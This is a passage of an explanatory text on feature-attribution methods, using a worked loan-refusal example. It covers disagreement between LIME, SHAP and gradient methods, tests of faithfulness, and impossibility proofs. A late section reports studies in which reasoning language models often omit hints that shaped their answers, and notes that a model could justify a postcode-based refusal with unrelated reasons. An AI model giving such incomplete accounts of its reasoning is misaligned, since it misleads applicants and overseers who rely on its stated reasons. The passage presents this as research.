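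Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that values from methods such as LIME and SHAP were not directly comparable, so they didn't expect the numbers to match. Interviewees looked instead at the top five or ten features, which 21 called the most critical information they relied on. They saw a disagreement when two methods put different features at the top. Eighteen also counted a difference in order as a disagreement, and 19 counted a difference in direction. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. This participant would have trusted the model after seeing the first explanation but not the second, so whether the refusal looked reasonable depended on the choice of method. Sixteen compared particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score.

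### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement between two explanations. Four of them use only the top k features, which are the k features with the largest numbers, ignoring the sign. The researcher picks k. The other two can cover any set of features the user chooses. The last column of the table compares gradient times input with integrated gradients for the refused loan applicant, using k = 2 for the first four measures and all three features for the others.

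| Measure | What it calculates | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same direction | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position and with the same direction | 0 |
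| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite) | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 1/3 |

Gradient times input gave (8, 4, 3) for missed payments, debt and credit use, so its top two features are missed payments and debt. Integrated gradients gave (2.67, 1.33, 3), so its top two are credit use and missed payments. Feature agreement is 1/2 because only missed payments appears in both lists. Rank agreement is 0 because missed payments is first in one list and second in the other.

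Rank correlation uses the formula

1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and gᵢ is the gap between the two positions of feature i. Missed payments, debt and credit use come first, second and third in one list, and second, third and first in the other. The gaps are 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 6, and the result is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

The formula assumes there are no ties. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives tied features the average of the positions they share and then correlates the positions. By that rule, the gradient and the Shapley values from zero have a rank correlation of −1 for the loan applicant. The other two features tie under both methods, but the gradient ranks credit use below them and the Shapley values rank it above them.

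### Defendants, borrowers, news and photographs

Krishna and colleagues used four datasets in their main experiment. The first describes 4,937 defendants by seven features, such as age, race and number of prior offences, along with the risk rating each received from COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The second, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The third contains sentences from news articles, which a model has to sort by topic, and the fourth contains photographs of objects, which a model has to name.

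The researchers trained four kinds of model on each of the two tables, one neural network on the text and another on the photographs. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case. For methods that rely on random sampling, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed or used many more than earlier work had recommended, so random error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found. They called a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation was below 0.5 or any of the other measures was below 0.75.

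The six methods form 15 pairs. On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of these pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods ranked those defendants' features in roughly opposite orders. The typical correlation was not necessarily negative. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but that median does not appear in the 2024 paper.

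Feature agreement was somewhat higher on COMPAS, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists had to share at least three features, and two random top-five lists would share 71% of their features on average, close to the 75% that Krishna and colleagues set as their threshold.

The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, whatever the measure or model. But both methods in the first pair disagreed with both in the second. This split matches a difference in what the methods calculate, since the first pair gives slopes and the second multiplies slopes by a distance.

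Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complicated model is harder to approximate, so the methods are more likely to make different errors. But the network was the least accurate of the four models on both tables. It reached 73% on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit, against 75% and 65% for logistic regression. A court or a bank choosing between these two would have had no reason to prefer the network, which needed a post hoc explanation. The most accurate models were built from decision trees and reached 79% and 73%. The study could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on those models, because the other methods need slopes and decision trees have no usable ones.

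The methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, possibly because 20 features can be ordered in many more ways than seven. To test this, the researchers added two datasets with 54 and 128 features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although with 128 features LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods.

The text results look worse. Each word of a sentence was a feature, and the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than one in ten of the top words appeared in the same position in both lists. But this measure is harsh. If one method put a new word at the top and otherwise kept the other's order, every shared word would move down one place and rank agreement would be zero, even though the two lists would give a reader much the same impression.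 Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input.

Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for ranks that are close but not identical. The two loan explanations in the table score 0.25 on this measure instead of 0. Agreement on COMPAS also rose. The researchers acknowledge that the extent of disagreement depends on the measure, but describe the reduction in disagreement as slight.

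On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient methods hardly agreed with one another; the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the picture, such as the outline of an animal, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the size of the features explains the difference in agreement. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they changed the methods and the feature size at the same time, but it is plausible. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so two methods could easily agree on the animal while ranking its thousands of pixels differently.

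### Choosing between two explanations

Krishna and colleagues then studied how people choose between explanations. They recruited 12 practitioners from industry and 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers; 12 of the 25 had also given interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions, drawn as bar charts, with a short description of each method. The researchers told participants to assume that the network had correctly rated the defendant as high risk.

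In 68% of the answers, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That figure can't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers hand-picked the cases. According to the main text, they picked cases with strong disagreement, but an appendix describes picking those with the highest rank correlation, which would have favored agreement.

Participants who saw any disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, but chose gradient times input in only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or the date of its paper, on the assumption that newer was better. Another 32% were based on intuition about which features ought to matter, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for data in tables. Hardly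 any of these reasons involved checking the explanation against the model. One participant admitted relying on KernelSHAP because it matched a guess that might not be true.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal that a model does something it shouldn't. Another participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data. If the network did rely on race, anyone who chose the more sensible-looking list would discard the evidence.

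The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of participants used personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to the participants in general, but it describes 12 of the 14 who had encountered disagreement. The study had 25 participants, of whom 20 had used explanation methods in their work and 19 answered the questions about it. Of the five who answered but were not among the 14, three said they had never really paid attention to the issue. Seven of the 14 made what the researchers call arbitrary decisions, such as using their favourite method or whichever had well-documented software. Another five had no answer, and some of them hoped that researchers would supply one. The remaining two tried to measure how faithful the explanations were. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession. Still,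 people who specialize in explanations should be better than most at resolving disagreements, and very few of these participants had a method for doing so.

### Different quantities under one label

Sarpong and Commey objected in July 2026 that many reported disagreements are not real disagreements. The gradient and KernelSHAP measure different things, as the loan example showed, so we should not expect them to match. In their view, a conflict between two methods tells us about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, treat absent features in the same way, follow the same path from the baseline to the case and test the same altered cases. Otherwise, the conflict reflects those choices. The COMPAS results support this view, since the methods that calculate similar quantities were the ones that agreed.

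They recommend four steps for anyone who finds two methods in conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what each does about absent features.
3. Rerun each method with a larger computing budget, to see how much of the gap is approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches and the gap remains.

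The six loan explanations pass the first and third steps, because they all describe the same score in terms of the same three features and every figure is exact. The second step removes the gradient, which has no baseline, and the comparison with the average applicant, which has a different one. But integrated gradients and Shapley values from zero pass all the checks and still divide the 4 points for missed payments and debt differently. Sarpong and Commey's general principle would rule out even this conflict, because integrated gradients follows a straight path and Shapley values switch features one at a time. The principle leaves very little to disagree about, because two methods that share all of these choices usually calculate the same thing and can then differ only by approximation error.

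This is a good defence of the methods, but it is less help to someone who receives a list headed "most important features" with no mention of slopes, baselines or absent features. Krishna's interviewees accepted that the methods produce different kinds of numbers, yet one still expected "consistent insights" about which features matter most and in what order. The interviewees could at least see both lists, whereas a refused applicant who receives one list can't know that another method would have produced a different one. She also couldn't carry out the four steps without access to the model. If the bank labels a slope and a share of a difference with the same words, she will think they measure the same thing.

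Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state their choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist that includes the output, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and the method's known weaknesses. A bank could similarly head its list of features "compared with an applicant who has no debt". That would be more honest than "most important features", but it would help the applicant only if she realized that a different comparison could change the order.

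### Merging the lists or changing the model

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite several attempts to build more stable attributions by combining explanations, but the combined ranking depends on which methods are included. In the loan example, if we average each feature's position over all six lists, counting ties as before, missed payments comes first with 1.58, credit use second with 2.17 and debt third with 2.25. If we leave out the list that compares her with the average applicant, debt ranks above credit use, with 2.1 against 2.2. An averaged position also doesn't correspond to any definite question about the applicant, such as what her score would have been without the debt.

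Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. A neural network normally learns by adjusting itself to reduce its prediction errors. They added a penalty for disagreement between two explanations of the same case, so that training minimizes

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much agreement matters. The disagreement term falls as the correlation between the two explanations rises. It combines the correlation of the raw numbers with the correlation of the ranks, because two lists can have nearly identical numbers in a different order, or the same order with very different numbers.

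They trained the networks to increase agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients, and tested them on three datasets with six or seven features each. With λ = 0.5, the average pairwise rank agreement between those two methods on California housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training, rising from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

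Training a network for agreement makes it somewhat less accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for a simple linear model, an ordinary network and a network trained for agreement. The last was trained with the settings that Schwarzschild and colleagues used most.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
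| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

The loss was at most 1.7 points, but on the housing data it removed half of the network's advantage over the linear model, which people can read without any explanation method. A different setting of the disagreement term, which used only the raw numbers, lowered the network to 80.3%, below the linear model.

The researchers worried that the training might produce agreement by making the explanations meaningless. To check, they added random features that could not help with prediction and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. The rate did not generally increase. With SmoothGrad on the bank data it fell from 43.1% of cases to 0.1%, but with SHAP on the housing data it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The training also made the networks more like linear models, but that alone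 doesn't account for the agreement, since another technique made networks equally linear and barely improved agreement.

Nobody has yet shown that this training helps people, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say that human studies will be crucial. The training also doesn't resolve a disagreement about an application the bank has already refused. The bank would have to replace the model, and the new one might decide some applications differently.

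### Changing what the explanation compares

Herbinger and colleagues keep the model unchanged. They define disagreement as any difference that comes from how methods treat interactions or fill in absent features. Sarpong and Commey would exclude almost exactly these differences. Herbinger and colleagues' procedure, GRANITE, repeatedly splits the cases into groups, much as a decision tree does, to find groups in which the average gap between two chosen explanations is small.

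The paper's toy model is 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that considers X₁ alone and averages over the values of the other variables gives it no effect, because +3X₁ and −3X₁ cancel out. A method that starts with all the variables and removes X₁ gives it all of 3X₁X₂. If we split the cases by X₂, both methods give 3X₁ in one group and −3X₁ in the other. X₄ is correlated with X₃, and splitting by X₃ reconciles the methods that keep correlations with those that break them.

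We can do the same with the loan if we look only at applicants who owe exactly one year's income. Removal and Shapley values then agree, as they did in the comparison with the average applicant, but debt again gets zero. The applicant would learn that her debt affected the refusal only if she noticed how the bank had defined her group. Splitting on more features would make the methods agree more, but it would remove more features from the list. Herbinger and colleagues also want the groups to be few and easy to describe.

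In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove that interactions between groups of features cause explanation methods to disagree and measures of faithfulness to conflict. If the groups do not interact, a single explanation is the best according to all of those measures. They also show how to choose groups that reduce disagreement for tables and images.

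In the loan formula, only missed payments and debt interact, so we can treat them as one feature called "payment and debt history". With a baseline of zero, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values now all give this group 4 points and credit use 3, which add up to the score of 7. The bank could defend this explanation more easily than any of the original lists. However, the applicant would no longer know how much of the 4 points came from her missed payments and how much from her debt. If she suspected an error in her file, she would have to check both. Larger groups make agreement easier still, and putting all three features into one group would guarantee it, but the explanation would then contain only her score.

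## Tests meant to show which explanation is right

Two explanations can agree and both be wrong about the model, so an applicant can't rely on agreement alone to decide which explanation to believe. Researchers have therefore tried to test explanations against the model itself.

### Why importance has no answer key

A bank can check a prediction of default because it eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but it never learns how much an applicant's missed payments counted in a refusal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Human judgement about what ought to matter is a poor substitute for that knowledge. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognizes birds in photographs. Marking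 the bird's outline as the correct explanation would be a mistake if the network relied partly on the background.

Knowing the whole model doesn't solve the problem either, since the loan formula, m²d + 3u, was fully known and still had six explanations. Every test has to assume a definition of importance, which favors methods that define it similarly.

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) call methods with a fixed formula, such as the gradient, faithful by design because they always calculate what they are supposed to. They also expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful. If faithfulness means this, a test for it can reveal a faulty calculation but can't help anyone choose between two sound ones.

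Researchers have proposed many tests. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where Timo Speith presented nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable systems, drawn from 160 publications. The count was preliminary, and Speith warned that many of the terms overlap or mean the same thing. Faithfulness is the most popular property. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of recent papers claimed to test it. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 23.5% either had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

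### Remove the top features and watch the score

The most common test, called comprehensiveness, replaces the features an explanation ranks highest with some neutral value and measures how far the model's output falls. A larger fall counts in the explanation's favour. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps those features and replaces all the others, in which case the output should stay high.

Both methods are easy to calculate for the refused applicant, who scored 7. Gradient times input ranked her missed payments first, then debt, then credit use. Integrated gradients ranked credit use first, then missed payments, then debt. The table uses zero as the neutral value.

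| Test | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature | score falls by 4 | score falls by 3 | gradient times input |
| Keep only the top feature | score is 0 | score is 3 | integrated gradients |
| Remove the top two | score falls by 4 | score falls by 7 | integrated gradients |
| Keep only the top two | score is 4 | score is 3 | gradient times input |

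Each list does better twice, and both results reverse when the number of features goes from one to two. This happens because removing either missed payments or debt also removes their product.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three well-known measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity uses the attribution's numbers to predict how much the output will change when the features change, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. Whoever runs the test must choose which changes to try, and if they are all tiny, the gradient will get close to the best possible score.

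*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods in removal tests is also highly sensitive to the choice of neutral value. Suppose we replace the applicant's values with those of a borrower who has also missed two payments and owes a year's income but uses none of her credit. That borrower scores 4 and gets the loan. Replacing missed payments now changes nothing, while replacing credit use lowers the score by 3, so integrated gradients wins the first row of the table instead of losing it.

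### Remove, retrain and test again

Removal also creates cases unlike any the model has seen. If a network misclassifies a photograph covered in grey patches, the patches may have hidden something important, or the network may have failed because it wasn't trained on patched photographs. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.7% of intact test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a network trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

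Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore works in four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the method.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on invented data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked the useless features first. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

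They then compared methods on three collections of photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than chance. Both compute an explanation for each of 15 noisy copies of a picture. VarGrad then takes the variance of the results, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

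Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in ROAR, which is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanation was about. The bank described earlier scored people on income alone, in a town where postcode matched income exactly. A correct explanation of its model puts income first. If we remove income and retrain, the new model will predict just as well from postcode, so the correct explanation will seem wrong. Hooker and colleagues reply that if we test several levels of removal, accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. That helps to identify duplicates, but it doesn't show which of them the original model used.

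Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem with ROAR. Blurring an explanation uses no knowledge of the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet blurring explanations before running ROAR improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the improvements were small. The likely reason is that blurring groups the removed pixels together, and a network can guess scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing part, such as a bird's head. In photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it only 28% accurate.

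This casts some doubt on the original comparison, which VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared won. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' lead may come from the shape of the regions they removed.

### Scramble the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested only whether explanations of image classifiers depended on the model at all. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels an explanation method ranks highest. They computed one for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computed the map again. With random weights, the network can no longer recognize anything, so the map should change.

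In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled a coat. They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from both versions hardly changed even when the entire network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture without a trained model. People judging these maps by eye could easily have found them convincing, because outlines usually coincide with the object in the photograph.

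Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a less clear result. The shape of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixels' scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original. These methods therefore pass the test only if the comparison includes the signs.

The same check would be useful for loans. Software that lists whatever is most unusual about an applicant would produce sensible-looking lists, but the check would show that they stay the same even if the bank replaces its formula with a random one.

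Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A map of random noise, drawn afresh for every network, would pass because it changes each time, but it would explain nothing. Failing is not always conclusive either, because the result can depend on the pictures used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

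### Build a model with known importances

If real models have no known correct explanation to test against, researchers can try to construct one. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, did so for three kinds of data. The first was silhouettes of artificial birds made of separate parts, such as a beak and wings. They removed each part, measured how much the model's output changed, and treated that change as the part's true importance. The training data included incomplete birds, so missing parts were not new to the model. The second kind of data was the outline of each silhouette, recorded as a sequence of distances from its centre. The third was a table with three numerical features.

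They tested nine methods, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on all three kinds of data. The table shows five of the nine. Overlap measures how closely an explanation matches the answer key, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Separation measures how well an explanation distinguishes relevant pixels from random ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, separation | Sequences, overlap | Table, overlap |
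|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |

No method did best on every test. With the same pictures and the same answer key, LIME had the lowest overlap on the silhouettes but the best separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its good separation to the way it divides a picture into regions, which let it ignore the background even though it often assigned importance to the wrong part of the bird. RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and measures how the output changes, did best on the sequences.

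The researchers defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature fell by one of 100 equal steps. This is nearly the definition of a slope, which is what the gradient measures, so the gradient's near-perfect 0.980 on the table is unsurprising. If they had set each feature to zero instead, the method that removes features would have matched the true importance by definition. The test is a good way to find out which methods measure the effect of small changes, but it can't show that this effect is what importance means.

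In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) built answer keys by inventing data with 20 features, only five or six of which mattered, and then trained a network on the data. LIME's feature rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with the key when the rule behind the data was a weighted sum, but only 0.23 when it contained products of features. Katakam's own method, also called AGOP-IxG, had the highest rank correlation on all three invented datasets.

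But this key came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network, which had also memorized random errors in its training data. Gradient times input follows almost the same formula as the key, yet its correlations were only 0.40 to 0.52, presumably because the network had learned something different from the true formula. An explanation that described the network accurately could therefore lose points, even though explanations should reveal a model's flaws to the people it refuses.

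### How far the tests agree

The same method can do well on one test and badly on another. The gradient passed the scrambling check and scored almost perfectly on the synthetic table, but did no better than chance under ROAR. Guided backpropagation failed the scrambling check, but on the bird photographs, one of Hooker's collections, the best ROAR results came from VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared applied to guided backpropagation. Katakam's method won clearly on the invented data, but under ROAR it came last of five on real income data and third on credit-card defaults. The five methods were nearly tied on both real datasets, so those rankings mean little, but the method did not repeat its clear win.

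*DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness measures on models that read documents. It calculated the correlation between each pair of measures' rankings of the explanation methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One measure correlated moderately with others, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two measures did not correlate with any of the rest and also distinguished poorly between the explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

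That is sensible advice for researchers, but averaging the measures wouldn't produce a neutral result. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that such measures usually give only a rough idea of how a method compares with other methods, not of how good it is in absolute terms. The best of several methods could therefore still be poor.

Shanklin and colleagues try to explain the conflict by writing eight measures in a common form with three parts: which altered cases to compare with the real one, what response from the model counts as favourable, and how to combine the results. The measures differ in these choices, so they calculate different quantities, and better instruments wouldn't make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that everyone shares the general idea that faithfulness means accurately describing the model's behaviour, but that a bare list of features can be read as different claims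 about that behaviour. "Missed payments, debt" could mean that the score depends on these two features, or that they alone would be enough to produce a high score.

This fits the loan example well. However, the finding that the tests share an idea depends partly on which tests were selected. Their common form includes only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs, so it excludes ROAR and any test that examines the model's internal workings. Researchers who think faithfulness concerns a model's internal steps may disagree about more than details.

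### Choosing a test for one purpose

A test can still identify the best explanation once somebody has fixed the purpose. Suppose the applicant suspects that one entry in her file should have been zero, and wants to check the most damaging entry first. The right test is how far the score would fall if an entry became zero, and the removal method measures exactly that. Missed payments and debt tie at 4 points, ahead of credit use at 3. Another list would do better on another test, but that doesn't matter for her purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to evaluate explanations this way, by their usefulness for a definite task such as finding faults or auditing a model.

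Shanklin and colleagues examined how far a real purpose determines which explanation is right. They studied a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing the reasons a lender gives a refused borrower. The procedure groups related features, calculates Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and reports the groups with the largest values.

The purpose does help in choosing the reference, which should be someone who only just qualified. The procedure allows this, but the bank's illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

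Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 points to a borrower's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the credit-use entry were false, the notice would give the borrower no cause to check it.

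Ranking features by the effect of removing each one works in this example but fails in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither feature gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. A concrete purpose rules out many explanations, but it may have to be as narrow as "which single entry should I check first?" to leave only one.

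### Language models that explain their own answers

A bank could also have a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, assess an application and write an explanation. Many such models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An applicant could read this text without training, which is an advantage over a bar chart. But a model can write plausible reasons that had little to do with its answer, and Bove and colleagues note that there is often no guarantee that an explanation obtained by prompting is faithful.

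Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by asking a question with and without a hint at the answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice and count how often the stated reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. For a loan, the hint could be a postcode. If changing the postcode turns an approval into a refusal and the stated reasons cover only missed payments, they omit a factor that affected the decision.

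In another test, researchers cut the model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake, let the model continue from there, and see whether the final answer changes. If it never does, the written steps probably weren't producing the answer. This test can mislead too, since a capable model may notice the mistake and correct it.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same reasoning, because one checks whether the text reveals what caused the answer and the other checks whether the text itself helped cause it. The answer may depend on every written step, even though the steps never mention the postcode that led to them. Or the reasoning may mention the postcode, even though the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning.

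At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended a third idea, that an explanation is an argument that a conclusion is valid and need not describe what the model did. Clark's group has a language model generate such an argument, then asks it about each fact and inference, and calls the explanation faithful if the model's answers agree with them all. Stumpf and colleagues record that this helps developers find and correct a false belief. But it would be poor protection against discrimination, because a model that refused someone because of her postcode could generate a sound argument from her missed payments, give answers that agree with every step, and count as faithful.

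### What an applicant can check without help

An applicant can't run most of these tests. Removing features requires access to the model, and ROAR also requires the bank's training data. Even specialists often don't know how to check an explanation's quality. But some checks can be done without the model or the training data.

She can compare every fact in the explanation with her own records. A false entry may be her best reason to dispute the refusal, but this check doesn't test faithfulness, since even a perfectly faithful explanation will repeat a false entry. If the explanation includes numbers, she can ask what they should add up to. The numbers from gradient times input added up to 15 for a score of 7, so they can't be shares of her score. She can also request the explanation twice. Some methods rely on random sampling, and if the order of the factors changes when her file hasn't,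 she shouldn't rely much on that order.

If the lender offers an eligibility calculator that uses the same model, the applicant can change one entry at a time. Halving her credit use would bring her score to 5.5, which is still a refusal, while one fewer missed payment would bring it to 4 and get her the loan. With a language model, she can change a single detail and present the case again in a new conversation, preferably several times because the answers can vary by chance. If the decision keeps changing with a detail that the model's reasons never mention, those reasons are incomplete. These tests wouldn't tell her which list of important features is right, but she could learn whether a particular change would have made a difference.

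## Proofs of what feature rankings cannot tell

An applicant who can't test changes on the bank's model has to guess their effect from the explanation. If the explanation shows a large number beside her debt, she may conclude that repaying some of it would change her score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many kinds of model the numbers don't support such a conclusion, however skilfully she reads them.

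The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score (or average score, if the baseline is a group). It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users generally consider strengths.

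### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a bank scores people on a single feature x, the amount they already owe in units of €10,000, and a higher score is better. An applicant owes €10,000, so x = 1, and the baseline is someone who owes nothing. The bank might be using either of these models:

Model A: score = x

Model B: score = 3x − 2x²

Both models give the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 1. Complete methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, must attribute the whole difference to the features. There is only one feature here, so they all return 1 for both models.

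But the slope at x = 1 is 1 in model A and 3 − 4 = −1 in model B. If the applicant repaid €1,000, her score would fall to 0.9 under model A and rise to 1.08 under model B. Model B is plausible, because a bank might treat some borrowing as evidence that a person repays her debts and more borrowing as a burden. The attribution correctly describes the effect of owing €10,000 instead of nothing, but the applicant needs to know the effect of owing €9,000 instead of €10,000.

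A third model's score could rise to 1 at €5,000 and stay flat from there. This model would also give her debt an attribution of 1, although repaying €1,000 would not change her score. An attribution of zero can mislead too. If the score were 4x(1 − x), she and the baseline would both score 0, so her debt would get an attribution of 0. Yet repaying €1,000 would raise her score to 0.36.

### From one feature to a theorem

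Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a test between two hypotheses, such as "her score would rise" and "her score would fall". For each hypothesis, they measure how often a reader is right in the worst case when it is true. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin is right half the time under both, and someone who always answers "rise" is always right under the first and never under the second, so either way the two rates add up to 1. They prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can make the rates add up to more than 1.

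The proof builds two models that behave differently but have identical explanations:

1. Choose any two behaviours for the models close to the applicant, and give her the same score in both.
2. Build each model as a sum of single-feature functions. Linearity then allows each feature to be handled separately.
3. Away from the applicant, raise or lower each function until its average over the baseline is the same in both models.
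4. Completeness now forces each feature to have the same attribution in both.

Suppose a reader who sees these numbers answers "rise" with probability p. She is right with probability p if the bank uses the first model and with probability 1 − p if it uses the second, and these two probabilities add up to 1.

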